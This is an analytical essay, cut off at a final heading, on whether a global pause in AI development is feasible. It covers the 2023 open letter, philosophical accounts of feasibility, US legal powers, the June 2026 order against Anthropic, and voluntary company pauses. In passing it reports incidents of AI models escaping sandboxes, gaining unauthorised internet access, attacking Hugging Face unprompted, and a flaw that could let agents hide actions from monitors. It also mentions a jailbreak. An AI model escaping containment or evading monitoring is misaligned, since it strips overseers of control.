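# Is a Global Pause in AI Development Impossible? How to Judge the Claim

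## What a global AI pause would be, and why many call it impossible

A global pause in AI development is a halt, in all the countries that matter, to developing AI systems more capable than a stated limit. States could agree to it by treaty, or the most powerful states could impose it. People would keep using existing systems, and under most proposals companies could keep building systems below the limit. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company heads have argued over whether the world should pause and whether it could. The two disputes are separate, because whether a pause is wise doesn't settle whether it is possible. People who call a pause impossible usually assume something about who builds advanced AI and with what equipment.

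### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets these values. Computers feed the function text and other data, compare its predictions with what came next, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes it as the longest and most expensive stage. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Running the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference and is separate from training.

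Compute is the processing power that training and inference use. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Half as many chips would need twice as long. A legal limit on the FLOP in a training run therefore limits the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, which is why so many proposals for a pause focus on who owns the chips.

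The chips come through a narrow supply chain. PauseAI, a group that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for a pause, lists the bottlenecks in *The Feasibility of a Pause*: only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, only TSMC can manufacture the most advanced chips, and only Nvidia designs the most advanced graphics processors, the type of chip most developers use for training. Other companies also design AI chips, but PauseAI's opponents seldom dispute that the chain is narrow. Developers install thousands of chips in data centres, where fast links let them work together on one model. One such data centre is the Stargate facility in Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra.

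Few companies can pay for all this. Each step up in capability multiplies the compute a developer needs, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), so the cost of staying at the frontier rises steeply. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Developers also need researchers who can design the training methods, and such people are scarce. The leading companies are American, followed by Chinese developers. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. ChinaTalk estimates that it is six or seven months, and that it would be thirteen or fourteen if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods.

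Advanced AI may not stay limited to a few large companies with large data centres, for two reasons. First, although reaching the frontier is getting more expensive, reaching any fixed level of capability is getting cheaper, because chips improve and researchers find training methods that need less compute. A model that needs a large data centre today may need a much smaller one some years later. Second, some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them, and a later ban on training would not remove the copies people already have.

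### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause reached a wide public about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute explained that it was not calling for a pause on all AI research or on systems already on the market. It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for how powerful a system is.

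More than a thousand people signed the letter in the first days and more than 30,000 in the end, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Others objected at once. In *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won't stop the race* (2023), Charles Mallows asked how a pause would happen, leaving aside whether it was a good idea. He saw no incentive for a company to stop work while investors were rewarding whoever was in front, because a company that complied might fall irreversibly behind competitors that ignored the letter or only claimed to follow it. He noted that nobody from OpenAI had signed, and no top executive of Microsoft or Google DeepMind. He thought governments would need a common purpose and trust in each other, with the United States and China acting together. He found it fanciful that one government could write suitable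 rules in six months, and preposterous that the whole world could. Other critics called the letter unenforceable, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

No laboratory paused in response. Companies spent vast sums on infrastructure for larger models, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI was following its own schedule. His statement also showed a weakness in the demand, since a laboratory between two large training runs could have observed much of a six-month pause without changing its plans.

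### Kinds of pause

Half a year after the letter, people who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous debated a pause online. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023). The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month halt itself, and many participants had signed the letter as a compromise between the positions they actually held. Those positions differed on what would stop, who would stop and for how long.

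The mildest version stops only public release. Companies keep training, but hold each new model back longer for safety tests. A stricter version stops training above a limit, which is what the letter asked for. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus, 2026), by Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describes a way to build such a limit into chips. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which restrict certain operations that training requires. Existing models would keep running. A still stricter version would halt research, including the small experiments and new methods that make later training runs cheaper.

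ChinaTalk compares limits on compute or methods with delays in release. The limits reduce American companies' lead, but the delays may reduce it only slightly, because Chinese developers learn from released American models. If those models come out six months later, Chinese developers have about six months' less material to learn from.

Pauses differ in who stops. A single company can pause without a treaty. In what Alexander calls a "surgical" pause, the leading laboratory waits until it is close to building something dangerous, then uses its lead over its rivals to work on safety. A single country can pause by law. PauseAI assumes that developers elsewhere are far behind, so it maintains that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would halt development at the cutting edge. A global pause covers every country able to build a frontier model, or at least denies chips to those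 that refuse to join.

A pause may last for a fixed term, such as the six months in the letter or the roughly ten years in Fithian and Holliday's plan. It may instead last until a condition is met. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim wanted a pause to continue until governments had set up an agency that could examine frontier models much as drug regulators examine medicines. Or a pause may have no end date, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for when he complained that the letter did not go far enough.

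An objection to one kind of pause may not apply to another. Some worry that chips would keep improving while training stood still, so companies would advance suddenly once the pause ended. That is a reason to doubt a six-month halt to training, but a much weaker reason to doubt a plan that also stops the production of training chips. The fear that a rival will catch up applies with full force when one company or country pauses alone. In a global pause the rival has stopped too, and the difficulty is checking that it has. Mallows's point that six months is too short to write rules for the world doesn't apply to a pause that lasts until the rules exist. Astral Codex Ten quotes Manheim as saying that what surprised him most about the debate was how misleading the terms were, and that he thought many opponents were opposing something other than what supporters had in mind.

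### Why the question became practical in 2026

The 2023 demand for a pause came mostly from people who did not control the largest training runs, but in September 2026 some of those who did made a milder version of it. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk had also said development needed to slow. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. Since then, he wrote, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. Two months later, while delaying his own company's next pretraining run by at least six weeks,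 he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then, Washington and Beijing had both reacted coldly to the September appeal. The industry analyst Ed Zitron complained in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* (2026) that nobody had given a substantive account of what "slowdown" meant.

### Three reasons for calling a pause impossible, and the reply

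People who say that a global pause cannot happen give three main reasons. One is that some organisations are beyond any government's control. A ban binds only people whom a government can find and coerce, and those most determined to continue will arrange to escape enforcement. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that illegal laboratories would form inside the pausing countries and use hardware in countries outside the agreement to avoid detection. The researchers least concerned with safety would join laboratories based abroad, and many could work for them remotely. Governments outside the agreement would welcome the investment and try to get ahead.

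Another reason is that AI work can scatter to small laboratories, and a government that can watch a few large data centres cannot watch every computer. Alexander, who does not reject every pause, grants in *Pause For Thought* that regulators can plausibly control supercomputers, at least in their own countries. But training methods need less compute every year and ordinary machines get faster. Eventually, even if it takes decades, people will be able to train on a laptop what now takes a data centre. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers, including ever older and weaker ones, or accept that someone will build the AI. He finds it hard to imagine a total stop that works for more than a few years, though he allows that one might delay AI by a few decades.

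The third reason is that the probability of an agreement is close to zero. Rival governments would have to want a pause at the same time, agree on terms, trust each other to comply, and keep to the agreement despite the large gains from breaking it. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 20 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.16 per cent. Gerald Monroe, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that a full moratorium "isn't going to happen without a series of extremely improbable events happening simultaneously". He pointed to nuclear weapons, which several countries built even though everyone understood the danger. One expert CNA consulted for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could prove even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties.

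Others claim that governments can control any organisation if they choose to. A laboratory has premises, staff, bank accounts and an electricity supply, all in the territory of some state that can make laws, seize property and arrest people. On this view a pause lacks only political will, the readiness of those in power to use it for a given end and accept the drawbacks. PauseAI argues along these lines. It says that laws, regulations and treaties can control companies, and that public opinion can too, to a lesser degree, through customers, investors and recruits. It also says that governments could track advanced chips as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. PauseAI concedes that governments themselves are a more complicated case, but it relies on politicians wanting to keep public support. It also expects that a government which sees uncontrollable AI as a danger to its own people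 will want to stop other countries from building it too.

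## Working out what an impossibility claim says

The claim "a pause is impossible" is too vague to test. One speaker may mean that no inspector could find a hidden data centre, and another that the US Congress will never vote for a ban. Evidence about hidden data centres doesn't help a reader judge the claim about Congress. Before judging either speaker's claim, a reader has to find out which pause the speaker has in mind, who would have to carry it out, and what the speaker thinks would stop them.

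The kind of pause matters because governments would have to watch every university and programmer to end all AI research, but only a few companies to halt training runs above a high limit.

The actor matters because a pause may be within one actor's power but not another's. The US government could order a company in California to stop a training run, but not a company in Hangzhou. A campaigner has no power to order any company to stop.

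As for the obstacle, people use "impossible" in at least four senses, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Sense of "impossible" | What the speaker claims | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| No technical means | Governments that wanted a pause could not detect or stop forbidden training | The equipment such training needs; trials of inspection methods |
| No authority | Nobody has legal power over some of those who would have to stop | Statutes and treaties; the location of laboratories, chips and staff |
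| No political will | Those who have the power will not use it | Votes, budgets, lobbying, polls, past decisions that cost as much |
| Merely improbable | A pause could happen but probably won't | Forecasts with stated odds, from people with a record of accuracy |

A lack of means or authority limits what people can do, while a lack of will affects only what they are going to do. Philosophers have written about this difference in work on feasibility.

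### What "feasible" means

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Nicholas Southwood reject two simple definitions of "feasible". The first is "consistent with logic and the laws of nature". Neither logic nor physics prevents someone with no medical training from completing a brain operation, but the operation isn't feasible for that person. The second is "probable". In their example, a father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and he would give up little to do so. He is unlikely to go only because he is unlikely to try. Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying".

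On this definition, anyone who calls a pause infeasible has to argue that governments would probably fail even if they tried. Evidence that governments don't intend to try doesn't support that claim.

The political philosopher David Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, separates what people can't do from what they won't do, and both from what they can't bring themselves to do. His example is Bill, who dumps his household garbage by the roadside because that is easier than taking it to the dump. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he is too selfish to stop. Estlund still counts him as able to stop, because a person can do something if he would tend to succeed if he tried and didn't give up. Bill's excuse would be no better if everyone else were equally selfish. Likewise, if every government is unwilling to pause, it doesn't follow that they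 are unable to.

The words "and not give up" matter for a policy that has to last for years. Suppose a government starts a pause and drops it after losing an election. On Estlund's definition, the country was able to pause but gave up. Anyone planning a pause would still want to know how likely a government is to give up.

Southwood and Gilabert (2016) press a well-known objection to defining feasibility by what would happen if someone tried. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* illustrates it with an imagined case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and someone is drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no prospect that he will try. The definition counts the rescue as feasible, which many people find wrong. Estlund leaves phobias and compulsions out of his argument and allows that some of them may excuse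 people from a duty altogether. A government that opposes a pause because its leaders prefer the revenue resembles Bill. One that would fall from power the day it proposed a pause is closer to Phelps, and it would be misleading to call its reluctance a mere lack of will.

Feasibility also comes in degrees. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose a categorical test and a comparative test. The categorical test rules out whatever conflicts with a hard constraint, such as the laws of logic or of nature. For example, no country can give every citizen more than the average national income. The comparative test ranks the remaining options by how likely they are to succeed if someone tries, given the soft constraints. These are economic, institutional and cultural obstacles that make success harder but that people can sometimes change. Some critics doubt that hard and soft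 constraints separate so neatly. Still, a global pause breaks no law of logic or physics. Cost, rivalry and secrecy are soft constraints, so the useful question is how feasible a given pause is compared with other policies.

A claim that a pause is impossible should include a date, because what is possible can change over time. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Holly Lawford-Smith points out that she can't speak Portuguese but can enrol in a class and learn it. She concludes that what is feasible later depends partly on what people do now. A government without a register of advanced chips may be unable to enforce a pause this year but able to in three years if it starts a register today.

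### When the actor is a group

The father, Bill and Phelps are individuals who can each try, but a global pause has no such single actor. Lawford-Smith illustrates the problem with the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. One picker can't save the harvest, but a fruit-pickers' union can, because it can make decisions and coordinate its members. If one person is willing to pick and the others refuse, there are enough people to pick the grapes but nobody to direct them. Lawford-Smith counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not "uncoordinated aggregates of individuals".

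The philosophers' definition is hard to apply to a pause mainly because the world has no procedure for trying to pause. The sentence "the world could pause if it tried" may therefore be true even if nobody can bring a pause about. Estlund holds that a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do their parts. He doesn't claim that this is sufficient, and Southwood explains why it isn't. Even when each member can do his part, the members may be unable to work together. Southwood adds that many of the most important questions in politics depend on whether a disunited collection of people can become a group that acts, and he suspects that philosophers need a different account of feasibility for such cases. The journal article *Feasibility* defends a revised version of the definition for a similar reason, which is that some things people demand of groups look feasible but aren't.

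For practical purposes, a reader can break the claim into steps and name an actor for each:

- Could the US government stop its own companies if it tried, and could the Chinese government stop its own?
- If both wanted a pause, could they write an agreement that each could check?
- Could anyone bring the two governments to want it?

A government can try to do something, although even then its legislators, officials and courts have to act together. Two governments can try jointly only after they have agreed on something.

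Brennan and Southwood also warn that people say "we ought to" when they mean that somebody else ought to, such as the managers of the group. They insist that the actor who ought to do something must be the same actor for whom it is feasible. Campaigners who say "we could pause AI" often break this rule, because the people who could do it are heads of government.

### Whether one can discuss feasibility "in a vacuum"

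This change of actor was central to an online debate between two writers. One favoured an international treaty to stop the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work. This writer didn't claim the treaty was likely to be feasible, and expected it to take a huge amount of work. But if the other writer strongly believed it was infeasible, the first asked, had anyone worked out the case for that and debated it seriously? The first writer argued that building such a system probably takes a great deal of compute, which governments could plausibly regulate.

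The sceptic answered that one can't discuss feasibility "in a vacuum", and gave the example of abolishing the electoral college, the body that formally elects the US president. Congress could pass a constitutional amendment and the states could ratify it, so abolition is technically feasible, but it isn't really feasible for someone who wants it to happen. If every player preferred a pause that all of them kept, the sceptic wrote, the only question left would be the technical one of whether a treaty could prevent secret breaches. But the US government seemed to have no interest in a pause, and voters would probably not push it into one, since AI didn't appear among the country's most important problems in Gallup's polls.

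Both writers can be right, because they have different actors in mind. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. The necessary legislators would succeed if they all tried, but one citizen trying alone would almost certainly fail. The questioner meant the governments that would sign a treaty, and the sceptic meant the people who would have to persuade them.

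The questioner was right to want a worked-out case, since a critic can't check a claim that a pause is infeasible unless it names an obstacle. The sceptic admitted having no "rock solid case" and doubted that anyone ever could have one. The sceptic was right that a campaigner choosing how to spend the next five years needs to know whether persuasion can work, but that is an empirical question too. The questioner relied on the trend in opinion, as more and more people in government and the AI industry seemed to take the danger seriously, while the sceptic relied on the current level of opinion. Polls repeated over several years would show whether concern is growing, and elections would show whether it changes votes.

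The comparison with a US constitutional amendment is imperfect. A global pause is harder in one respect, because the Constitution sets out a procedure for amendments and no such procedure exists for a pause. But it may be easier in another, because it could need the consent of far fewer governments than the 38 states an amendment requires.

### Four statements

In ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, David Howell quotes Greg Benson, a professor of computer science and chief scientist at the software company SnapLogic, who calls a pause "virtually impossible at this point". Benson's reasons are that the technology is spreading and that individuals can build and run their own language models, and he asks how anyone would enforce a pause. He is saying that governments lack the technical ability to enforce one. The article is undated, but it refers to the open letter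 "published earlier this year", so it comes from 2023.

Benson's reason would make a ban on all language models unworkable. But the letter asked laboratories to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and an individual who runs a small model at home doesn't break that rule. To test the claim against the letter's pause, one would need to know what equipment it takes to train a model above the limit, how fast that requirement is falling, and whether inspectors could find the equipment. Evidence of what individuals could build in 2023 doesn't settle these questions for 2026, because both the most advanced models and the cheap ones have changed since then. Benson would instead restrict which industries and applications may use the models. Those rules would also need enforcing, although a regulator can find a bank that uses a model more easily than a hobbyist who runs one.

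Muhammad Amir, a doctoral student in international relations at Deakin University, defines his target as a conditional slowdown of the most capable systems, verified among the few actors able to build them. He concludes that the race runs on "a distributed ecosystem of capital, fear, and expertise that no single regulator commands". The Australian Institute of International Affairs published his essay, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, after June 2026, since it discusses events of that month.

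The last words describe a lack of authority. They are true, but they leave open whether several regulators, each with power over the companies in its own territory, could do together what none can do alone. One could test this by listing every organisation able to train a model above the limit and identifying which government has power over it. If the list is as short as Amir's definition implies, the dispersal of capital and expertise matters less than his conclusion suggests. He also reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The suspension concerned the use of models, not training, but it shows that one government had authority over one leading company.

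Elsewhere Amir says that the flaw in the case for a pause is political, because Washington and Beijing don't trust each other, and that inspectors can't examine a model as they examine a reactor. The first claim is about political will and the second is about technical means. He also cites export controls, which didn't stop the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from producing chips they were meant to block. But this shows how a government responds when a rival tries to hold it back, which is a poor guide to how it would treat a limit it had agreed to.

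*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay online by February 2026, calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy", meaning roughly that an actor does better by continuing development, whatever its rivals do. It concludes that no rational actor concerned with its own survival can choose to pause. Despite the word "can", this is mostly a claim about willingness, since a government that judges a pause to be against its interests may still be able to order one. The exception is the essay's argument that nobody could verify compliance, which concerns technical means.

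Two kinds of evidence would test the essay's argument: what governments believe they would gain by getting ahead, and how often inspectors would catch cheating. A commenter challenged the essay on both points, arguing that cheating is less tempting if the winner of the race may lose control of its own AI, and that inspectors could verify compliance if nobody built giant data centres or the most advanced chip factories. The writer replied that the danger lies in what a system can do, which a limit on compute may not capture.

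**Capital rules.** Around June 2026, a commenter on an online essay in favour of pausing soon called a pause both impossible and "a dangerous governmental overstep". The commenter wrote that laboratories won't stop their research, because "capital runs America". The comment was a few sentences long and cited no evidence. Its main claim is that the will to pause is missing, because the people with money don't want a pause and the government does what they want. One could test this by checking how often Congress and presidents have imposed heavy costs on rich industries against their wishes, and whether investors would still object if the same rule bound their competitors. The claim covers only America, not China. Calling a pause an overstep also fits badly with calling it impossible, because a government can overstep only by doing something it is able to do.

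Another participant asked whether the laboratories would carry on if the president sent thousands of federal agents to their headquarters and had bankruptcy judges dissolve them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the US government lacks the power to stop the laboratories, but it gives no reason to expect that a president would use that power.

### From "will not" to "cannot", and from "could" to "would"

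The commenter on capital made the most common error in this debate, which is to treat evidence that people will not do something as evidence that they cannot. This makes it harder to see what would have to change. Engineers need to invent better inspection methods if governments can't detect forbidden training, but those methods alone won't produce a pause if governments can already detect it and don't care to. A low probability of a pause is consistent with either case. If governments had a 5 per cent chance of trying to bring about a pause, and a 60 per cent chance of success if they tried, the probability of a pause by this route would be only 3 per cent. The error can also be self-fulfilling, because officials who believe that a pause is impossible have no reason to attempt one.

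Supporters of a pause make the opposite error when they show that governments could stop the laboratories and then write as if they would. PauseAI's argument that states can control companies and track chips supports the claim that governments could. Saying that a pause lacks "only" political will makes that obstacle sound small, but persuading two rival governments to pause may be harder than inspecting all their large data centres.

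Estlund defends very demanding ideals, but his work doesn't support this second error. He borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but who will never write it if he accepts. Many philosophers think he should therefore decline, so that the journal can presumably ask someone else. Estlund takes no side on that, but he calls any proposal for a new institution worthless if it ignores how people will behave. The sceptic in the online debate feared this kind of pause, with AI development nominally illegal while the American and Chinese governments both ran well-funded secret programmes. Both governments could keep such an agreement, but the sceptic thought that if they signed it and broke it, the world would probably be worse off than with no agreement.

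## Judging whether AI companies can be stopped

People who say that governments can control any AI company point out that its premises, staff and money are within reach of some state's police and courts. The company is also a legal person only because a state registered it, and a state can dissolve it. On this view, no company could hold out for long against an order to stop training. This is hard to dispute as a claim about force, since even the richest AI company has no army.

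Force without legal authority may not last, though. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners complied under protest and sued. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president could not do this without authority from Congress, and the government returned the mills. A president could probably close an AI laboratory overnight, but would need a law that the courts accept to keep it closed.

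### Powers short of seizure

American officials have milder powers over AI companies, most of which Congress created for other purposes.

| Power | Legal basis | What officials could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence before foreigners receive a model or chip, even inside the United States | Aimed at transfers to foreigners, not at training by US citizens at home |
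| Licences to train | None in federal law | Forbid training above a stated size without a licence | Congress would have to pass a statute |
| Procurement bans | Defence procurement law on supply-chain risks | Stop the military and its contractors from using a company's models | The company keeps its other customers |
| Court orders | Antitrust, consumer-protection and state company law | Stop unlawful conduct; break up or dissolve a company | The government must prove a breach, which can take years |
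| Emergency production law | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Put government orders first; direct scarce materials and facilities to defence | Congress meant it to secure production, so a ban on training would stretch it |
| Electricity | State utility law; Federal Power Act | Delay new grid connections; redirect power in an emergency | Federal emergency powers exist to maintain supply, and companies can generate their own |
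| Chips | Export controls abroad; emergency production law at home | Deny chips to foreign buyers; give some domestic buyers priority | No statute plainly allows rationing just to slow AI |

A licensing law would fit a pause best, but none exists. Existing legal powers work indirectly. In 2023, for example, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, an order President Trump revoked in January 2025. Officials can use such reports to see who is training what, but a reporting rule doesn't stop anyone. In principle, a court could also dissolve a company. Delaware, where many large American companies register, lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but no current law treats training a large model as an abuse.

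Chinese officials face fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020 they stopped the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin, and later made the company restructure. China also requires developers to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the public. So the claim that governments can't control AI companies is, if anything, weaker for China than for the United States.

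### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the underlying model and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 adds safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. The US Commerce Department took three days to act against the models, which is faster than one would expect from the comparison that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

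According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using the two models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company decided it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, and it did so that evening. Its other models stayed available.

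The letter gave no details of the danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that officials had told the company about a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that people could probably use it to get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

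Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and to cooperate with the government.

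### The disputed legal basis

The government never published the order or named the statute behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict their dealings with particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a commercial product.

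Lutnick's announcement supports this reading. According to the text quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, re-exports or transfers within a country, "including deemed export". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. This rule explains how an export control could apply inside Anthropic's own offices, but it doesn't show that the order was lawful. A court might have questioned the connection between a chatbot's hacking ability and weapons of mass destruction, but the two sides settled the matter by negotiation.

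Some observers doubted the stated motive as well. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness about national security. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

### What the order stopped

The case is strong evidence against the claim that companies cannot be controlled. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and by its own account hundreds of millions of people used the model. The company said publicly that it thought the order was a mistake, but it obeyed within hours, without an officer having to visit its premises.

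Anthropic's compliance is weaker evidence that companies would obey a long pause. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon, so it stood to lose much less by obeying than it would have under a permanent ban. It had also just filed for a share listing, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a dispute with its regulator. A company facing years without its main product might go to court or lobby Congress.

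The complete shutdown also depended on circumstances that could change. The order covered only foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls to determine their users' nationality. If companies install such controls, a similar future order would leave American customers with full access.

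Most important for a pause, the order restricted access to two finished models. As far as its published terms show, a US citizen at Anthropic could have trained a new model throughout those 18 days without breaking it. The ban on foreign staff may have slowed some work, and Ball speculated that people worried about AI might welcome this. But development of that line continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic released successors to both models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In an online discussion that summer, one participant called a pause in public release without a pause in development "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought its effect on safety was roughly neutral, because it slightly weakens the incentive to develop new models, but outsiders can examine a company's internal systems much less than its released ones.

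The government put pressure on AI companies in two other ways in 2026. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the armed forces to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work. Anthropic challenged this in federal court. Three months later it had a new flagship model and a valuation close to a trillion dollars, which shows the limit of a procurement ban. The other case is less well documented. A participant in the same online discussion mentioned a government request to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A request has no legal force, though after 12 June any developer had reason to take one seriously.

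### Pauses that no government ordered

No laboratory paused in response to the open letter in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without a government order.

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in. The pause was narrower than the headline suggests. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a two-week pause in "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on the latest models. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed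 its largest planned run of this type until 28 August.

The second pause was broader and shorter. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then suspended training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and internal use that let those models operate other software. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September.

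OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training more than three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had meanwhile reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. If the pause had been part of a treaty, the other parties would have learned from the company itself, more than three weeks late, that training had resumed.

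Anthropic's first slowdown was partial. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself.

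On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and more time for alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January.

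METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. If the whole trend slipped by six weeks, the tasks systems could complete at any given date would be about 21 per cent shorter than otherwise. The true effect is smaller, because the research continued and other companies didn't stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks is a real setback for a company with rivals that close.

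Tech Trenches plays down Anthropic's pause, arguing that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see the new run begin. The news was also old, because Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The article accepts that there was a delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It objects that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends, and that the products that earn money came out on schedule.

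These pauses disprove the claim that an AI company will never stop training voluntarily, but they don't show whether one would stop for long enough for a rival to overtake it. The longest pause was planned to last a few weeks more than the shortest, and each company set its own terms.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

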